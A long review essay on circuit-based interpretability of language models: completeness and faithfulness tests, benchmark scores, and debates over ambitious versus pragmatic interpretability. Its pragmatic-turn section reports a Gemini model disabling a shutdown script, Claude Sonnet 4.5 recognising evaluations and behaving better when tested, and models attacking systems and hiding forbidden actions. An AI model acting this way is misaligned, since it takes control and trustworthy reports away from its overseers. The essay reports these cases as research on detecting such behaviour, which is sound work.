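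Gao and Gao also use "completeness" to mean that heads chosen on one set of prompts keep their role on another. The twenty readers passed this test, as the drop of 0.74 nats shows. Ablating 24 brakes on new prompts raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads. Machine-learning researchers would normally call this validation on held-out data. It can detect heads that seemed important only by chance, but it cannot reveal a missing head. The new prompts also came from the same pools of sentences as the old ones.

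The circuit is not minimal in the strict sense, which requires every head to be necessary by itself. Ablating the most important reader alone reduces performance by only 0.09 nats. Gao and Gao did not run Wang and colleagues' more lenient test of minimality. They argue that large groups of heads are unavoidable because no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads.

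### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Faithfulness scores help choose between circuits only if better circuits get better scores. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* on pairs of equal-sized circuits. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the model's. They measured behaviour on 100 other prompts by how often the circuit gave the model's answer or, for one task, a valid answer.

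The circuits came from four search methods, applied to four tasks that include the indirect-object task. The methods were ACDC, EAP, a version of EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), and Edge-SP, which learns a mask. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which faithfulness preferred the circuit with worse behaviour:

| Search method | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
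| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

The columns differ in what the researchers substituted for the signals outside the circuit when they measured faithfulness. When they measured behaviour, they always substituted values from other prompts, so the first column is the fairest comparison. Random guessing would be wrong about half the time.

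The errors in the first column were usually small. On average, the preferred circuit matched the model's behaviour on 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points fewer prompts. With 100 test prompts, one point is one prompt. Many of the circuits also agreed with the model almost equally often. On the indirect-object task, those from EAP-IG agreed with it 98 percent of the time on average. Some of the errors are therefore probably due to chance. Others may not be errors, since a circuit can match the model's full set of probabilities more closely and still give a different top answer when two answers are almost tied.

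Geng and colleagues found much larger errors when they built circuits by swapping parts of published ones for random parts. On a task about completing a year, with zeros as the replacement values, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 53 percent of pairs, and choosing it lost an average of 26 points. With replacement values from other prompts, the worse circuit scored higher in 4 percent of pairs.

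Miller and colleagues had already found in 2024 that a single circuit's score shifts with the ablation method. Two of the choices they list combine into four different tests. A researcher can start from a normal prompt and destroy information, or start from a corrupted prompt and restore it, and can do either to the circuit or to the rest of the model:

| Starting prompt | Part changed | A good circuit |
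|---|---|---|
| Normal | Circuit | Its loss destroys the behaviour |
| Normal | Rest of the model | The behaviour continues without the rest |
| Corrupted | Circuit | Restoring it brings the behaviour back |
| Corrupted | Rest of the model | Restoring the rest does not bring the behaviour back |

The first row is the removal test, which Miller and colleagues treat as a measure of faithfulness rather than completeness. The tests in the second and third rows both check whether the circuit is sufficient. The third is easier to pass because information that the researcher restores to the circuit's components can also travel along connections outside the circuit, so missing connections may go unnoticed.

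Geng and colleagues' results on edited circuits show that the ranking of circuits can change along with their scores. This is more troubling than a uniform shift in scores, which would still let researchers compare circuits by testing them all in the same way.

They attribute the reversals to "context distortion". The circuit's components still receive inputs from outside the circuit, and during the test these inputs come from the wrong prompt or are averages or zeros. To check this, they restored some of the original signals in 100 pairs that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts. This corrected the ranking on both sets for 96 pairs. For 60 of them, it was enough to restore about 5 percent of the groups of connections, typically those into a single component.

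Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 selections of signals for each pair, which made it more likely that one would work by chance, although the same selection also had to work on the second set of prompts. They acknowledge that restored signals may perform part of the computation expected of the circuit. This suggests another explanation for the small repairs: if a circuit's rank depends on a few inputs from outside, the components that send those inputs may be missing from the circuit. They propose that future search methods check for this.

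Matching the model's answers is also weaker evidence of completeness than a good result on the all-subsets test. In this study, the published indirect-object circuit gave the same answer as the model 99 percent of the time, although it had failed Wang and colleagues' greedy search. The published circuit for completing Python function documentation agreed with its model only 34 percent of the time.

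### Other versions of the same task

A circuit can score well on a task and still fail when the wording or difficulty changes. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 versions of four tasks by varying the syntax, complexity or subject matter. In three language models, they found a circuit for each version and tested it on related versions. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit was less faithful than the new version's own circuit by more than the estimated noise.

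| Task | Pairs of versions | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in labelled boxes | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

If each direction of a pair is counted separately, 172 of the 272 transfers succeeded. Most of the pairs come from the box task, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. One circuit for this task had a faithfulness of 0.93 when the question was about the first object listed and 0.27 when it was about the eighth. Circuits for the repeated sequences transferred every time, so a change of wording does not always require a different circuit.

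If a circuit fails to transfer, it is an incomplete explanation of the wider task, even if it is complete for the version on which the researchers found it. Gao and Gao found this when they replaced arbitrary labels with meaningful ones, such as "animal" and "food". They separated the part of the margin that follows the examples from the part that follows the meaning of the words. The 79 heads kept only about a quarter of the first part. This led them to the other 110 heads, each of which barely matters on its own when the labels are symbols. With all 189 heads, the loss was 0.16 nats out of 2.87, which is within the margin of error. New prompts from the original pools would not have shown that these heads were missing.

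The opposite problem is a circuit that combines several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and box questions in equal numbers and searched for a single circuit containing 5 percent of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Examples used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

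The mixed circuit is at least as faithful as the separate ones, but it does not describe a single mechanism. Of its edges, 15 percent are shared with only the addition circuit, 55 percent with only the box circuit, 28 percent with both and 2 percent with neither. The usual criteria might not expose the mixture, because the circuit can include everything important, and edges that serve only one task still affect the average score over both.

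Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples by their attributions before searching for circuits. They treat the groups as untested hypotheses about different mechanisms.

### What the MIB benchmark scores

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB* to compare circuit-finding methods on the same models, tasks and ablations. They argue that researchers use faithfulness for two purposes. Some want to find the components that help the model give the right answer, while others want to find every component with a strong effect, including those that make the right answer less likely. The benchmark therefore has a measure for each purpose.

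Both start from the normalised faithfulness of Marks and colleagues. A method supplies circuits of increasing size, from 0.1 percent of the model's edges up to the whole model. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a fraction k of the edges, then

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, increases with a circuit's performance, even beyond the model's. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, increases with any departure from the model's performance, so 0 is best. If faithfulness were 1.5 at every circuit size, CPR would be 1.5 and CMD 0.5; if it were 0.5 at every size, both would be 0.5. Gao and Gao's circuit of 189 heads is the kind that would score well on CPR and poorly on CMD.

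Separating the two purposes also means that a method may need to supply different circuits for each. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition based on the benchmark, in which one method scores 2.43 on CPR and 0.03 on CMD for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. CPR can never exceed 1 + CMD for the same circuits, because f is never greater than 1 + |1 − f|. The two scores must therefore come from different sets of circuits, presumably one chosen for helpful edges and the other for edges with large effects in either direction.

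Neither measure tests completeness. Mueller and colleagues say their approach captures faithfulness and minimality together, since it rewards small circuits that perform well. They recommend CMD for explaining the full algorithm. That goal is close to completeness, but calculating CMD never involves ablating the circuit or any part of it. In the OR network, the circuit {a} has a faithfulness of 1 and adds nothing to CMD, even though it omits b. Arad and colleagues used the same two measures in the competition.

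The benchmark does count missing edges in one small case. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to perform the indirect-object task with a known circuit, and measured how often each method ranked an edge in that circuit above an edge outside it. Guessing would be right half the time, and the best method was right 81 percent of the time. Patching one edge at a time, which measures each edge's effect exactly, was right only 28 percent of the time, even though it had the best CMD on the same task in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, and that the effects of single edges may be a poor guide to the effects of removing many together. A single artificial model is limited evidence, but it shows that a method can score very well on faithfulness in one model and fail to find the known circuit in another.

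The benchmark also provides some evidence that conserving the total credit makes little difference. Arora and colleagues tested RelP on its tasks with Llama 3.1 8B and got an average CMD of 0.08. A simple gradient method that does not conserve the total also averaged 0.08, and a version of integrated gradients averaged 0.10. The components in this comparison are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so conservation could still matter more for single neurons.

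## The aim of a complete explanation

Many researchers who build circuits and attribution graphs have hoped to explain everything a network does in terms that a person can follow. Even a perfect circuit would explain only one behaviour, and an attribution graph covers only one prompt. The usual scores don't measure progress towards that goal, because the full model, treated as a circuit, scores perfectly even though nobody can follow how it works.

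### Completeness against interpretability

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, a survey of explainable AI, judge explanations by their interpretability and completeness. Interpretability means describing a system's internals in a way that people can understand, so it depends on what the reader knows. Completeness means describing how the system operates "in an accurate way". An explanation is more complete if it lets someone anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. For a neural network, a list of all its operations and parameters is a perfectly complete explanation.

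A computer can use the full list of parameters and operations to predict every output, but the list tells a person almost nothing. ResNet, an image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion operations on each image. At one operation per second, a person would need more than 300 years to predict a single classification.

Gilpin and colleagues think it is hard to achieve both goals at once. One method they review, DeepRED, turns a network into decision trees that closely approximate it but can be very large. Another, LIME, fits a simple linear model that is easy to read but describes the network only near one input. They recommend judging a method by how it does at every level of detail, from the most readable to the most complete. They also call it unethical to win users' trust with a simplified description whose limits the users can't understand. In lecture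 slides on the survey, Gilpin writes that an explanation needs both properties and marks each of three existing kinds of explanation as having only one.

### Reverse engineering a network

Circuit research took its larger aim from the reverse engineering of software. In a 2022 essay, Chris Olah, who led early work on circuits at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, compared understanding a trained network to reverse engineering a compiled program. Compiling turns source code into machine instructions that are very hard to read, and a reverse engineer tries to work out what they do. In this comparison, the weights are the instructions, the architecture is the machine that runs them, and the activations are the program's memory. The reverse engineer therefore starts with what Gilpin and colleagues call a perfectly complete explanation, and still has to work out what the network is doing.

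In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah describes three kinds of object to study, which are features, weights and circuits. Features are properties of the input that the network detects, such as curves or floppy ears. Weights connect the features, and circuits are combinations of the two. A full account would have to identify all the features, interpret the weights between them and describe the circuits they form.

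Superposition made the first step difficult. According to this hypothesis, a network with too few neurons for its concepts stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) presents the research of the time as an attempt to solve this problem and so lay a foundation for more ambitious goals. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which Olah co-wrote, explains why finding every feature matters for safety. One deceptive circuit is enough to show that a model can deceive, but showing that it never will requires a claim about all its features, and a single missing feature could make that claim false.

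In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei describes the aim as an MRI scan for AI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. The comparison is ambiguous, because a medical scan can find a tumour without explaining how the brain works.

### Every detail or every relevant detail

In 1981, the philosopher of science Peter Railton described a complete explanation as an "ideal explanatory text", which would set out everything that bears on why an event happened, including all its causes and the laws connecting them. Nobody writes such texts, but on Railton's view an actual explanation gives some information about the ideal text, so it can be good while leaving out nearly all of it.

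Carl Craver and David Kaplan argue in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that adding details improves an explanation of a mechanism only if the details are relevant. Relevance depends on a contrast between what happened and what might have happened instead. For example, the brakes help explain why a car stopped rather than carrying on, but the colour of its paint does not. A complete explanation of a contrast contains all the factors that make a difference to it and nothing else.

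"Complete" can therefore mean containing every detail or containing every relevant detail. A list of all the model's weights is complete in the first sense. Wang and colleagues' all-subsets test doesn't distinguish between the two, since the full model passes it. Adding a minimality requirement gives the second sense, because the circuit must then match the model under ablation and contain only components that matter.

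The logit difference is also a contrast in Craver and Kaplan's sense, because explaining it means explaining why the model prefers "Mary" to "John". The choice of ablation can change this contrast. If activations outside the circuit are replaced with their averages over similar sentences, the circuit has to explain only which name comes next, but with averages over all training text it also has to explain why the next word is a name. Ablation methods therefore disagree partly because they test explanations of different things.

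Restricting an explanation to relevant details shortens it only if the question is narrow. Wang and colleagues could leave out 118 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads because they were studying one kind of sentence. A head irrelevant to those sentences may be essential for closing brackets or translating French. If the question covers everything a network does, nearly every component is probably relevant, and the two senses of "complete" mean nearly the same thing.

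### Explaining the system as a whole

An account of the whole could still be short if it described how the parts are organised rather than listing them. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook defend this aim in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They argue that explainable AI's divide-and-conquer strategy produces separate explanations that don't combine into an understanding of how a trained system works, which they consider necessary for safety. They recommend the coordinated strategies of the life sciences, where researchers combine many kinds of experiment to work out how an organism functions.

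A large collection of circuits would not necessarily provide a complete explanation of a network. Circuits share components and can interact, and the components in a published circuit may be unusually easy to understand. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) acknowledges that neurons picked at random from the weight-sparse transformers Gao and colleagues trained are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits they isolated.

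A mathematician commenting on Leo Gao's essay raised the possibility that researchers could divide all the relevant inputs into small sets, each with its own mechanistic explanation, and still have no explanation that covers them all. Experiments by Rai, Geva and Yao give some reason to take this seriously, since their circuits often failed to transfer to other versions of the same task.

### The case for aiming at full understanding

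Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, wants researchers to keep trying to understand neural networks fully. His first reason is that this would help them diagnose a model's behaviour. A programmer can look for a bug by printing a few values at a time, which takes many experiments and can mislead, or use a debugger to see directly what the program is doing. A mechanistic account would similarly help researchers distinguish hypotheses that predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be.

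The second reason is that future AI systems will probably differ a great deal from today's. A safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Someone who understands why it works can better predict which changes would break it.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* says that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but proposes two ways to measure progress. One is to predict a feature's activations from a written explanation, substitute the predictions for the real activations, and check that the model still performs well. The other is to apply causal scrubbing, or a stricter successor, to a circuit and check that performance doesn't drop. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so for now they use weaker ones and count it as progress when methods pass increasingly strict tests.

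Leo Gao compares the indirect-object circuit with the newer sparse circuits as evidence of progress. The older circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all. Sparse circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the new method, as Gao partly concedes, because Wang and colleagues explained an existing model, while Gao and colleagues trained new ones to be easy to explain. The next goal is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. Gao writes that full understanding might not be possible at all.

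One commenter thinks that it is not, and considers three versions of the goal:

1. A person could answer any question about the AI system. This is unattainable because the system contains far more detail than one person can hold.
2. A person could answer any particular question, given enough time to look up the relevant details. But to be certain of the answer, that person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the system that might overturn it, which again requires all the detail.
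3. The answers would be much more reliable than those from other methods, though not certain. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but now thinks that self-repair and components that work against the right answer make it hard in practice.

The objection to the second version is convincing if the answer has to be certain. But engineers routinely rely on large programs that nobody has read in full, so the third version seems more worth arguing about. The commenter doubts that this version still counts as ambitious.

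#### Neurons with one main job

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata, is the most encouraging recent work for the ambitious programme. Cammarata argues that researchers were wrong to blame superposition for neurons that seem to serve several unrelated functions. If he is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons directly, without training a sparse autoencoder to separate those functions.

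In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90 percent of these halves have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

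The two figures come from different models and methods, and the new one depends on what counts as a single job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to voyages and steam engines in general. A more controlled result comes from the image model InceptionV1. The first researchers to study its last layer could interpret almost none of the neurons. Cammarata found 99 to 100 percent easy to interpret in a version with ordinary architectural improvements and the same size and training data.

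Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, naming neurons is only the first step in Olah's programme, and small gaps still matter to anyone who wants to rule something out. In a model with 350,208 neurons, the largest number that Li and Subramani counted, a 3 percent gap would be about 10,500 neurons that nobody understands.

### Whether a model of terabytes has a short explanation

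In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the whole approach is mistaken. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Explaining the model this way would mean compressing it by a factor of at least a billion. If that were possible, they say, the model itself could probably be made far smaller and more efficient. They quote a similar argument by Geoffrey Hinton that if simple rules could explain how a network recognises pedestrians, people would have used such rules to solve the problem long ago.

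They accept that researchers can compress a model considerably by picking out its main features. But the compressed account leaves out the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and these cases are often the dangerous ones.

The argument from size is weaker than it looks. An explanation can rely on what its reader already knows. "This neuron detects references to the Titanic" is 45 bytes long, but nobody could build the neuron from that sentence, so a short explanation doesn't imply that a much smaller model would work as well. An explanation can also describe how a model looks up capital cities without listing the capitals. And even a long, well-organised account that people consult one part at a time would suit the ambitious researchers, provided they can accept the uncertainty that the commenter described.

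The argument from rare cases is harder to answer. An account of how the model looks up capitals doesn't show which capitals it gets wrong. By Gilpin and colleagues' definition, adding these exceptions would make the account more complete, because it would anticipate the model's behaviour in more situations. But the account would also be longer, and there may be a great many exceptions.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's past results. In a 2020 test of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier, the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In a 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, researchers took months to find the components involved in one task, and those components worked less well when the format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline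 at detecting harmful requests.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts answers sceptics by listing cases in which interpretability led to better models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find the best image classifier of its time. The discovery of induction heads later helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to transformers. These examples show that the research has been useful, but the benefits all came from partial understanding, so they are little evidence of whether full understanding is possible.

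Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying AI from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule. Their preferred method, representation engineering, finds patterns of activity across many neurons and changes them to make a model more honest, for example, or harder to attack. They note that models often keep most of their behaviour when whole layers are removed, and conclude that we learn less from single components than from how the components are organised. Self-repair makes components harder to study, but researchers found many of the backup heads in GPT-2 small after removing the heads that the backups replace.

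### The pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once aimed to reverse engineer neural networks completely but gave up that goal. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, says the goal still seems far out of reach. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away, and larger autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones had left as error. Self-repair makes ablation results harder to interpret. Models now work through long chains of reasoning, use tools and choose words partly at random, which makes the computation much more complicated than a single prediction. Models built to be interpretable remain too expensive at the largest scale.

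The team pictures a network as a readable structure that drives most of its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Hendrycks and Hiscott have a similar picture. The team is willing to ignore the messy part, or to put an upper bound on its effect, and to accept an incomplete understanding of the network.

It now judges research by "proxy tasks", which are problems on current models that stand in for future safety problems. In one case, a Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. In Craver and Kaplan's terms, they wanted to know why the model resisted rather than complied, and they could explain this contrast briefly without examining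 the model's internals.

A second case shows how partial understanding can leave a result uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, scored 0 percent for misaligned behaviour on existing tests because it had become good at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of prompts to derive a direction in its activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. Google DeepMind considers this a success but notes that the direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it might have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts that this happened. A fuller account of what the direction represents would help to settle whether it did, which is the kind of use Leo Gao has in mind.

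The team also regrets judging sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error and loss recovered. A perfect score would have been excellent, but nobody could say what a better, still imperfect score made possible. When the researchers tried practical tasks instead, they predicted that classifiers built on the features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The features were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

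Critics worry that this standard would discourage research aimed at understanding. A 2026 forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that interpretability methods have to compete with methods that need fewer resources and never look inside the model, so the work that survives is whatever outperforms them, whether or not it produced understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post argues that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do.

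In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly focused on a long-term agenda "aimed at fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying how models think at several levels of abstraction.

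Lindsey's first reasons are about urgency, not impossibility. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning, so reading its written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

### What each side would count as success

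| Position | Goal | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao | Full understanding of how networks work | Explanations that pass the strictest substitution tests, starting with a model like GPT-1 |
| Cammarata | Understanding a network through its own neurons and circuits | Neurons whose jobs people can name, with experiments that confirm the explanations |
| Google DeepMind | Enough understanding to make advanced AI safer | Results on proxy tasks, such as uncovering a goal that other researchers hid in a model |
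| Lindsey | Help with current safety problems, alongside basic science | Catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and finding its causes |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Control of a model's high-level characteristics | Models that are measurably more honest and harder to attack |

Leo Gao would consider an interpretable GPT-1 a major success. Google DeepMind's team would ask what it was useful for, because they consider models as small as GPT-2 small too different from current models to be useful by default. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment met DeepMind's standard without explaining how the model recognises a test. It also doesn't rule out other ways the model might recognise one, and ruling those out was the original reason for wanting a complete explanation.

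## Whether the aim is a new standard or an old one renamed

Several critics think circuit researchers have given new names to old ideas. In *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, a 2023 forum post, Stephen Casper argues that the AI safety community has "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of interpretability research. One example is superposition, which other machine-learning researchers had studied since at least 2012 under the name "entanglement". Casper accepts that reframing can be productive, but thinks that here it left two groups working on the same problem without learning from each other.

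A commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a 2025 post by Lee Sharkey, argues that Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distance work on circuits from explanation methods with known weaknesses, and that the new methods keep failing in the same ways.

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) give a more measured history in *Mechanistic?*. They write that circuits were new in computer vision, where interpretability mostly meant highlighting important pixels. When the circuit researchers moved to language models in 2021, they joined a field that had studied neurons, attention heads and layers for about five years, and they largely continued its goals and methods.

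None of these critics discusses the completeness tests. Their charge could apply to the word, the tests, the thing explained or the aim, and may be true of only some of these. It is partly true of the word. In 2022, Wang and colleagues gave a new meaning to a word that Sundararajan and colleagues had used for the sum rule since 2017. Later circuit papers, however, used the word for the removal test, which already existed for text as "comprehensiveness".

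### Shared tools

Circuit researchers mostly use techniques that already existed for attribution to inputs. Zhang and colleagues sort attribution methods by technique, and they include a third kind of attribution, which credits a model's behaviour to its training examples:

| Technique | Credit to inputs | Credit to training examples | Credit to components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing or changing things | Occlusion, which covers parts of an image with grey squares | Retraining without one example | Activation patching |
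| Shapley value | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Gradients | Gradient times input | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Fitting a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

The similarity extends to the formulas. Attribution patching estimates what would happen if an activation a took its value a′ from another prompt, without running the model again for every component:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

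Here m is the score on the task. For inputs, the formula multiplies the gradient by the distance from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues developed integrated gradients to fix a flaw in this formula, and Marks and colleagues used the same correction.

Researchers have sometimes lost track of where these tools came from. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention a popular guide that credits activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. The guide classes the technique as mechanistic but does not class the 2022 paper that way.

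Defenders of a separate field can reply that shared tools do not imply shared goals. Zhang and colleagues discuss this view and accept that the three kinds of attribution developed with different motivations and standards of comparison. For instance, researchers compare component attribution with pruning, and data attribution with methods for selecting training data. Zhang and colleagues also concede that sparse autoencoders don't fit their classification, though they say it covers most of the representative methods.

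The tools are clearly old, but this is weak evidence that the standard is old too. SHAP uses the Shapley value, which came from game theory, and nobody concludes that SHAP is game theory under a new name. Showing that the standard is old also requires evidence from the tests used to judge completeness.

### Shared tests

That support comes from research on rationales, which are snippets of a text meant to justify a model's answer. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain et al., 2019) collected seven datasets with rationales marked by people and proposed two scores for how much a model relies on a rationale. Let m(x) be the probability the model gives to its own answer given the whole text x, m(r) the probability of that answer given only the rationale r, and m(x∖r) its probability given everything else.

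The scores closely match those that Marks and colleagues later used for circuits. The match is easiest to see after subtracting the circuit scores from 1:

| Experiment | Words | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation | sufficiency = m(x) − m(r) | 1 − faithfulness = (m(M) − m(C)) / (m(M) − m(∅)) |
| Remove the explanation | comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r) | 1 − removal score = (m(M) − m(M∖C)) / (m(M) − m(∅)) |

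The circuit versions use the same numerators, with components in place of words, but also divide by the difference between the intact and the fully ablated model. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 from the whole text, 0.90 from the rationale alone, 0.30 from the rest of the text and 0.20 from no text at all. Sufficiency is then 0.05 (lower is better) and comprehensiveness is 0.65 (higher is better). On the scales of Marks and colleagues, the same probabilities would give a faithfulness of 0.93 and a removal score of 0.13.

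The purpose is the same too. DeYoung and colleagues describe comprehensiveness as asking whether the rationale contains all the features needed for the prediction. They wanted to separate rationales that people find convincing from those that the model actually uses. These are their results for a classifier of film reviews, with four ways of ranking the words:

| Ranking | Agreement with human rationales | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
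|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME's rankings agree with people's judgments only slightly better than chance, but removing the words it ranks highest hurts the model most. The random ranking has the same role as the random sets of heads in Gao and Gao's experiments. Some rationales outperform the full text, as some circuits outperform the full model. On a reading-comprehension dataset, sufficiency for LIME was −0.079, so on average the model was more confident when given only the top-ranked words than when given the full text.

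Tests on images are older still. DeYoung and colleagues based their step-by-step removal of words on a test that Samek and colleagues proposed in 2016, which ranks the regions of an image by importance, deletes them in that order and measures how the output changes. *ERASER* removes the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words and averages the resulting drops in output. It averages sufficiency over the same percentages.

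*ERASER*, a 2019 benchmark for explanations that select words from the input, averages sufficiency over selections of increasing size. *MIB*, a 2025 benchmark for circuits, similarly averages faithfulness over circuits of increasing size and calls the result CPR. Apart from the scale and the choice of sizes, the averaged sufficiency equals 1 − CPR. But *ERASER* also measures how the model's output changes when the selected words are removed. *MIB* has no such removal test for circuits, so *ERASER* tests completeness more directly.

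Rationales and circuits still differ in two ways. A rationale explains one prediction and can change with every text, whereas a circuit usually has to explain a whole task. But attribution graphs and the eleven-neuron circuit of Korznikov and colleagues also explain single predictions, so this difference doesn't always hold. The more basic difference is that deleting words changes the model's input, while ablating components changes the model itself. Only ablation can trigger the kind of self-repair that Wang and colleagues found.

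Faithfulness and the removal test are therefore largely old tests under new names, applied to a new kind of object. The all-subsets test, however, has no counterpart in *ERASER*.

### Shared weaknesses

Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients with axioms because they distrusted tests that alter the input. If deleting the highest-ranked pixels barely changes the output, the attribution may be wrong, the model may be behaving badly, or the altered image may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Circuit researchers have the same problem, because a circuit may score badly either when a component is missing or when the replacement activations are unnatural.

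One remedy for removed inputs is to retrain the model on data with the same inputs missing, so that it is trained on examples with such gaps. DeYoung and colleagues mention retraining but use the existing model. Retraining would be less suitable for circuits because the retrained network could learn a new way to do the task, and the researcher would no longer be testing an explanation of the original network.

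#### Explanations of networks that learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. The experimenters put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using an analysis that was standard at the time, they found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. They had tested a great many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

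Méloux and colleagues collect similar results from AI. Researchers have used saliency maps, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and methods based on causal abstraction to produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper adds a small demonstration with an untrained, randomly initialised version of the language model BERT. Several patterns in its activations on 300 film reviews correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on those activations did better than chance.

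The obvious control is to run the same method on a trained network and on a copy with random weights, and trust only findings that are clearly stronger in the trained network. For classifiers trained on activations, this control removed some false discoveries and greatly reduced the size of the remaining effects. Méloux and colleagues still consider it a very weak test.

Casper has a related worry that when researchers look for a circuit by switching parts off, they could find a subnetwork that performs the task differently from the full model. In 2020, Ramanujan and colleagues showed that pruning the harmful weights from an untrained network can leave a subnetwork that performs a task. The removal test partly guards against mistaking such a subnetwork for the model's own circuit, because removing a circuit that the model doesn't use should leave the behaviour intact.

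#### Several explanations that fit equally well

Méloux and colleagues trace many of these failures to interpretability tasks that are not identifiable. They define a task by three choices: the questions an explanation should answer about the model, the kinds of explanation allowed, and the measure of error. A task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest average error. Otherwise, the result depends on arbitrary details of the method.

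Completeness can help narrow down the candidate circuits. In the OR network, {a}, {b} and {a, b} are all perfect if judged only by their output when run alone. Of these, only {a, b} passes the all-subsets test. The test is less effective in the network a + 5b − 5c, where both {a} and the full model pass.

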